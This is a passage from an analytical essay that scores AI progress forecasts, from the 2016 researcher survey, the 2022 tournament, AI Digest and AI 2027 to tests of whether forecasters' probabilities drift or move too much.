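Trend extrapolation needs judgement too, because someone has to decide when a trend will end. The battery article reports that costs fall 28% with each doubling of total production, and that production grows 60% a year. Extending both trends from 2024 to 2050 gives a price of about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The article projects $27, presumably on the assumption that growth will slow.

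### When judgement has beaten a rule

Nuclear specialists beat baselines that ignored what was known about individual countries, while energy experts lost to models fitted to years of data on the technologies they were forecasting. The different results may reflect the strength of the baselines more than any difference between the two groups of experts. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on long-run risks also lost to trend extrapolation.

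The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators Tetlock and colleagues replied to, suggests that expertise helps most when events follow causes that are regular but not obvious. Everyone forecasts well when the causes are obvious, and nobody does when they differ from case to case. Building a nuclear bomb requires known steps, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. The forecasts fit this explanation. Given a random pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not, the chance that specialists gave the higher probability to the right one fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25. For non-specialists it fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders it fell from 86% to 75%. But Treisman offered the explanation after seeing the results, and two topics are too few to test it.

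Experts are often the only source of information about a new technology with no cost history, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains. Even then, it may be better to ask them about the technology's design than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much it needs customising for each site, then look up how quickly costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The check covered only three technologies, and the researchers already knew their actual costs.

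AGI has neither a cost history nor earlier cases, so setting a baseline for it takes judgement. If AGI arrives by 2036, a forecaster who gave that a 10% chance in 2020 will score better than the 4% version of Davidson's baseline and worse than the 15% version. If it doesn't, the order will be reversed. A scorer should fix the start date, what counts as one trial and the chance of success on the first trial before the outcome is known, and then report the result against several versions of the baseline.

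## The record of AI forecasters since 2016

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. But many forecasts of smaller things, such as test scores, company revenue and the date when AI will manage a particular task, have come due. These forecasts come from AI researchers, superforecasters, newsletter readers and a well-known scenario. Apart from a 2016 survey, their records cover about three years or less.

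### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, 352 AI researchers told AI Impacts how many years they thought it would take for each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events after the release of ChatGPT and judged the researchers' overall view of the pace of AI progress "just right".

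A more detailed check in February 2023 supports that verdict. The checker counted 10 of the 32 tasks as done, and the forecasts had implied about nine. The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor.

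An accurate total does not show that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. The base rate was 10 in 32, or 31%, and a forecast of 31% for every task would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' score. The table groups the tasks by the researchers' median date, and its third column is linearly interpolated from the stated probabilities.

| Years until a 50% chance | Tasks | Expected number done | Number done by February 2023 |
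|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5.5 | 8 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 6 to 8.5 | 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 20 to 50 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

AI did more of the tasks that the researchers predicted were ten years away than of those they predicted were six to eight years away. The tasks done earlier than predicted included writing Python code and answering open-ended questions, and the late ones included beating the best StarCraft players and folding laundry. The researchers' dates scored better than the average of 0.27 expected from shuffling them among the tasks at random, which suggests they had some sense of the order. But the difference is only about 1.6 standard deviations, so luck could explain it.

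The score also depends on a few disputed verdicts. The checker first put it at 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers objected. Readers also disagreed about whether AI could write a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Counting that task as done would worsen the researchers' score to 0.24, slightly worse than the base rate's. The researchers also gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at the video game Angry Birds within six years. This counts as a miss, although no leading laboratory seems to have tried.

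The 22 unfinished tasks provide little evidence about the accuracy of the longer forecasts. A forecast with a median of 50 years gets an almost perfect score if the task is still unfinished after six and a half years, whether the task eventually takes 8 years or 80. One task with a 50-year median was devising and proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. When researchers were asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-40 song, their median answer was ten years away, but when asked for the chance of it happening within ten years, their median answer was 27.5%. The check used only the first kind of question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on a later survey in the same series, treats such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. It also notes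 that the respondents are experts in AI, with no known skill at forecasting.

Forecasts in a 2022 repeat of the survey seem to have been less accurate. Respondents estimated that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months. The 2016 group's good overall result may therefore be partly due to luck.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It set 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

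| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Christiano's scoring rule uses the ratio between the two probabilities, which ranges from 2.2 to 3.7 in the experts' favour across the four questions. The same general improvements in language models raised all four results, so the questions are closer to a single test of how fast AI was improving than to four separate tests. The right figure is therefore closer to the typical ratio, 2.8, than to the product of the four ratios, about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI.

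Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

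The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be luck. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts would have done better in a tournament with more AI questions and worse in one with more climate questions.

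The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's participants with a sample of educated members of the public and with two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Participants easily beat the public sample, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, but individual participants failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

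The median of a group's forecasts is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts because their errors partly cancel. If the right answer is 10 and five people forecast 4, 9, 12, 15 and 30, they miss by 6.8 on average, while their median, 12, misses by 2. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, so if a group as a whole is too pessimistic about AI, its median will be too.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "nothing changes" would have done badly on the AI questions. The combined result reflects the mix of questions more than how well a simple rule can forecast AI.

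Early closing also affected which AI questions were scored. The olympiad question asked what year AI would win gold, and it was answered by 2025 only because AI won so soon. Otherwise it would still be open, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would not yet count. The three benchmark questions don't have this bias, and the forecasters underestimated the results on all three.

The organisers had hoped to learn whether accurate short-range forecasters hold particular views about long-range risks. They found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the study could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. Luck in the short-range scores also lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation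 in accuracy is luck, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.21.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 did. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Epoch AI, a research group, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

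The last column of the table below divides the actual change by the change the median respondent forecast, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score during the survey, the table uses the higher score.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
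| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

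Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. All five were more accurate than a forecast of no change, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. On public concern, the no-change forecast was much more accurate, because respondents expected a jump that did not happen.

The survey gave respondents a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Respondents in effect forecast 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains about 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue, and faster growth than respondents expected explains the rest.

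Four further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first three ratings and dropped the persuasion category. The median forecasts for the first three have a Brier score of 0.26, no better than always answering 50%.

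Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group doing slightly but not significantly better. This is a weak test of whether short timelines are associated with good judgement, because nearly everyone in the survey had short timelines by the standards of most AI researchers. Only one respondent in ten expected human-level machines after 2040, so the comparison was mostly between people who expected them by 2030 and people who expected them in the following decade.

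### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The project included specific numbers so that it could later check its predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace in the story. A pace of 100% means the predicted change happened on time, and 50% means only half of it had happened by then.

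The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, nine months of events in the scenario would take about 14 months. Results varied widely between predictions. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, which is 19% of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

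The way of averaging changes the overall figure:

| Method | Pace |
|---|---|
| Average within each category, then across categories | 58–66% |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75% |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. If those seven averaged 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, averaged 53%, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. Weighting the five categories equally would cut computing power's weight from 47% to 20% and lower the average to about 63%.

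The writers prefer to average by category because they are mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and computing power alone can't settle that. The reason is sensible, though they gave it after they had seen the results. Averaging by category also produced the figure least flattering to their own scenario, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to look good.

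Mistakes and revisions affected some of the grades. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a given success rate, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve the writers published in 2025. But that curve contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace their model should have predicted. The story also predicted how much AI would be speeding up software research at the end of 2025. The actual speed-up fell short mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so the shortfall came more from a lower starting point than from a slower trend.

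Most of the story's descriptive predictions got good grades too, but some were easy to get right. One passage described how companies train models to follow written rules, which the writers acknowledge was already true when they published. The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the writers now think the lead was two months at most.

In August 2026 the writers graded the scenario again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Neither grade can be converted into a Brier score, because the scenario gives no probabilities. It describes the single course of events the writers thought most likely. Because progress can be delayed in many ways, that course reaches a milestone earlier than the date by which they would give it a 50% chance of happening. They should therefore have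 expected events to fall somewhat behind the scenario, and a pace of 65% or 80% doesn't show by itself whether their beliefs were too optimistic.

### Records that forecasters keep of themselves

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions and 67% with full credit. The choice matters most for the predictions made in 2025. Two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses, so their success rate is 20%, 45% or 70%.

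The writers choose, word and grade the predictions themselves. They publish a reason for every verdict and advise readers to be suspicious of partial successes, which makes mistakes easier to find. But they give no probabilities, so readers can't check their calibration. The record also lacks a baseline. The writers say that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the typical event had a 20% chance, but ordinary if it had a 50% chance. To know which applies, someone would have had to estimate those chances before the results came in.

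The writers did best on industry, where they scored 75%, and worst on geopolitics and investment, both at 38%. Those two categories contain only four predictions each, so one different result would change either score by 25 percentage points. The writers also explain many of their misses as bad timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 export controls on chips were central to the dispute. They were right to count it as a miss, because almost any prediction of change will seem merely early if people wait long enough.

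Collections of famous predictions show a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of the 11 predictions had settled, and only one, a gold medal at the olympiad, had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

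That 20% hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. The site's operators chose attention-grabbing predictions, and bold predictions are more likely to fail. Predictions with early deadlines also settle first, as in the earlier example of 100 milestones. The rate excludes the six open predictions, three of which the site describes as on track.

### Todd's comparison in October 2026

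Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18.

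Many of his numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) adds that monthly surveys also cover the general public. Todd joined in August 2025. His essay gives these results:

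| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
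| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Panellists underestimated all five. Results on the first two exceeded Todd's forecasts a year before the deadline, although he had been more optimistic than most. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The date of the comparison exaggerates the pattern of underestimation. Four of the five forecasts were about the end of 2026, and Todd wrote in October. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the actual figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd himself forecast that the leading companies would have $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, and he thinks that may be too high. The result will enter the record in January, after the underestimates.

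Todd compares groups of people with one another but not with a simple rule, and the FrontierMath numbers allow a rough one. The best score rose to 40.7% over 2025. The starting point could be 2%, the best result when the AI Digest survey opened, or 24%, the score of OpenAI's o3 a few weeks later. The trend could also be in percentage points or in odds, the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. Odds suit scores that run from 0% to 100%, since a straight line in percentage points eventually passes 100%. Extending each trend by nine months, to September 2026, gives:

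| Start of 2025 | Trend in percentage points | Trend in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, so all four versions of the rule were too low, and only the 91% version came close. Someone who wanted to make the experts look bad could have picked that version after seeing the result. But even the lowest version, at 53%, was well above Todd's end-of-year forecast of 32%. The rule had an advantage because it used data up to December 2025, while Todd answered that August. Todd says he made a related mistake by treating benchmark scores as if they rose by equal numbers of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

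The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The 2016 researchers had likewise forecast that AI would take 50 years to prove publishable theorems, which improved their score in 2023 but would lower it now.

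Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but judging his skill would require a list of his other predictions.

Todd also grades himself, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He reports that three of his formal forecasts fell inside his stated range and two were far too low, and that about three of his informal ones from March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow. The benchmark and revenue numbers are public, and the misses are too large for generous grading to explain, even if Todd, who has long argued that AI will arrive soon, welcomes evidence that everyone underestimated it.

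### Were those who expected fast progress right?

The records give some support to the view that people who expected fast progress have forecast AI well so far, but not necessarily to the further conclusion that they deserve more trust about when AGI will arrive. The tournament's AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI outcomes, and company leaders came closer to the pace of the last 18 months than most panels did.

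The records also have limits that the number of resolved questions hides:

| Forecasts | Longest horizon scored | Who graded them | Direction of the errors on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 6.5 years | An outside researcher | Overall pace about right |
| 2022 tournament | 3 years | The organisers | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | 1 year | Organisers and partner groups | Mixed, revenue much too slow |
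| *AI 2027* | Under 1.5 years | Its writers | Too fast on most measures |
| *State of AI Report* | 1 year | Its writers | Not reported |
| Expert panel, in Todd's essay | 16 months | A member of the panel | Too slow |

Most of the errors since 2022 occurred because AI systems improved faster than people expected, so they are correlated. If 30 forecasts were too low and their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about two independent forecasts.

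Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores much more consistently than its wider effects, though the revenue forecasts are a large exception. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, and panels correctly expected little effect on employment.

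Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, either. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagreed about timelines in large part because they disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Erdil expected AGI to take decades. Someone with his views could forecast every benchmark correctly and still expect a long wait. That may be why people with short timelines were no more accurate than people with longer ones in the AI Digest survey, and why short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not associated with any particular view of long-range risk.

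The optimistic camp has not been consistently accurate either. *AI 2027* predicted faster growth in software benchmark scores and company valuations than occurred in its first year. Later, progress was faster than its writers had expected. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took a new METR report to mean that AI was already speeding up progress at one company by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. The most aggressive of their own models, published in August, had given this less than a 4% chance. But the speed-up is an estimate, and METR's range for the company's overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so it can't be counted in a track record the way a test score can.

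### Why repeated errors still count

A shared cause weakens the evidence from 30 errors made at the same time, but it is a poorer excuse for errors made one after another, because forecasters can see each surprise and raise their next forecast. Reality should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's medians half the time, even after a surprise. Underestimating progress once because AI sped up is bad luck, but doing so again a year later, after seeing the speedup, suggests a habit.

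The evidence since 2022 comes from roughly three rounds of forecasts: the tournament's, made in 2022, AI Digest's for 2025 and the panel's for 2026. In all three, results were above the median forecast more often than below it. In the AI Digest round, they were above it on five of the seven measures in the table. If forecasters had no bias, all three rounds would lean that way one time in eight. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, and the rounds overlap somewhat because the tournament's olympiad question ran until 2025.

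Suppose forecasters either have no bias, so that reality exceeds their median forecast 50% of the time, or habitually expect progress to be too slow, so that it does so 80% of the time. Each round that comes in above the forecast favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and three rounds favour it by 1.6³, or about 4. Someone who initially gave the second hypothesis a 20% probability should now give it about 50%. Treating 30 underestimates as independent would favour it by a factor of more than a million, and a reader impressed by a long list of underestimates is implicitly treating them this way.

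Superforecasters, AI researchers, members of the public and a writer who already expected fast progress all erred in the same direction on benchmarks. They had different training and incentives, so one profession's blind spot can't explain the pattern. But they read much of the same news, and several seem to have made the same technical mistake of linearly extrapolating scores that don't rise linearly.

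It makes sense to raise short-range forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue from panels that haven't yet corrected themselves, and to raise superforecasters' forecasts most. Todd says he has already made such a correction, so raising his forecasts further could overshoot. How much to adjust a ten-year forecast is still a guess, because every record from after 2016 is shorter than five years.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Under Christiano's rule, the experts would gain 3.2 bits of credit if he has said so, and the superforecasters would gain about 0.12 if he has not.

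## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

Before long-range questions resolve, researchers can examine how a forecaster's probabilities change, because some patterns of change are irrational whatever the outcome.

### Why a forecast should not drift

A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance today but expects to say 50% next month should say 50% now, because they already believe the evidence will support it. A rational forecast therefore equals the average of the forecasts the same person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

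The rule concerns averages, so most changes can still be in the same direction. On the earlier ten-year question about an event with a 10% hazard rate, the correct forecast is 65% when the question opens and 61% a year later if nothing has happened. The forecast has a 90% chance of falling to 61% and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, so its expected value after a year is still 65%. Anyone who looks only at open questions will see the forecast fall every year, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

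The rule against predictable drift doesn't apply to median dates. With a constant hazard rate, the median date moves a year later for every year the event doesn't happen, so someone who always says that AGI is 20 years away may be consistent. Testing for drift requires probabilities for a fixed date, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale rule into a test. If a forecast goes from p to q, then:

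- movement = (q − p)²
- uncertainty before the change = p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%
- fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement and simplifying leaves (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, and q equals p on average, so this expression is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step, and so over any number of steps. When a question resolves, uncertainty drops to zero, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty of the first forecast.

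For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

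A forecaster might say 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and then 0.8 before the event happens, which counts as 1. The movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.25. The starting uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the ratio is 1.19. This 19% excess doesn't by itself show that the forecaster moved too much. Even a perfect forecaster of whether two fair coins both land heads, updating after each flip, gets a ratio of either 0.33 or 1.67.

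A single path of forecasts counts against a forecaster only if its total movement is extremely large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the total movement of a rational forecaster who starts at 50% exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and they suspect that the true limit is about 1.3. For a start of 30%, their formula gives about 2.5, ten times the movement in the example. Too little movement on one path never proves that a forecaster is irrational, since a rational forecaster may approach the right answer in tiny steps.

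For the test to be usable, it has to be averaged over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about 15 resolved questions with starting forecasts of 30%. They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, the movement in prices was close to the fall in uncertainty.

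A likely reason is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) shows with experimental and market data. AI forecasters regularly see weak evidence, such as product launches and benchmark scores, but only occasionally see strong evidence.

### What the test misses

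A forecaster who climbs from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points makes nine moves, each with a squared change of 0.01. Total movement is 0.09, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9. The ratio of movement to uncertainty is therefore exactly 1, the average expected from rational updating. But if a forecaster climbs like this on every question, anyone could predict their next forecast. Augenblick and Rabin's test detects a tendency to return towards 50%, and they say other tests are better at finding drift towards one answer.

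Failing the test is evidence of incoherence, but a forecaster with no skill can still pass it. Suppose someone gives a constant 30% on every question, and 30% of the questions resolve yes. The final jump adds 0.49 of movement for each yes and 0.09 for each no, which averages 0.21 and matches the starting uncertainty. If only 10% had resolved yes, the average would be 0.13, and the mistake would show up as a ratio of movement to starting uncertainty of 0.62. While the questions are still open, though, any constant forecast passes, because neither movement nor uncertainty changes. The constant-hazard baseline for AGI also passes.

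If a forecaster's probabilities regularly swing too far, a baseline that moves only part of the way from their old forecast to their new one will beat them in the long run, without any knowledge of AI. A few dozen AI forecasters who published probabilities for fixed dates every quarter would provide enough data to check this.

### Grilo's test of Metaculus questions

Grilo applied the test to the community prediction on Metaculus, using only the second half of each question's life because he supposed early predictions were less reliable. He couldn't reject the hypothesis of rational updating for all 5,335 questions or for the 199 about AI.

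Grilo's result is weaker than it sounds, because he tested each question separately, and a single question hardly ever fails the test. He also calculated the ratio of movement to fall in uncertainty for each question, then averaged the ratios. That average was −43, because some questions had almost no fall in uncertainty, or a rise. Augenblick and Rabin recommend dividing average movement by the average fall instead. With that method, his figures give 0.0238 / 0.0191 = 1.25 for all questions and 0.0219 / 0.0144 = 1.52 for AI.

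Those ratios suggest excess movement, but the AI questions depend on one another, and their total movement is only about 4.4, just above the minimum of 3. The set also mixes yes/no questions with numerical ones, and p(1 − p) is the wrong measure of uncertainty for the numerical questions.

Questions with more excess movement had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.26 overall and 0.36 on 33 AI questions. Overreaction could explain this, but so could surprising events, which make forecasts jump and questions harder to predict.

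### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has published more of the revisions to its forecasts than most forecasters have. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The table gives the dates by which two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

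| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
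| 16 August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Newspapers made the AI 2027 forecasters' shift towards later dates look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and others compared 2027, the scenario's most likely year, with later medians. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time.

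A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later simply because AGI has not arrived. Someone who assumed a constant hazard rate would have moved theirs nine months later between April 2025 and January 2026. Over that period, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half.

### News or drift?

The group can point to news behind several of its revisions. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the group's model, and because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the group's April 2026 move to earlier dates partly to new models and a revised version of METR's time-horizon data. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also made a change that is harder for an outsider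 to check, cutting the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Lifland's longer record looks more like drift. His median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. Real surprises explain some of them, such as faster progress than he expected on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. But he has forgotten exactly why he made two of them, and he attributes one at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. If he could have foreseen that influence, he should have allowed for it in his earlier forecasts.

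80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. One large surprise to all of them could explain this, as could a shared habit of updating too slowly.

The November 2026 revision followed METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained points on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. The public version leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the speedup, so readers can't judge how large a revision the report justified.

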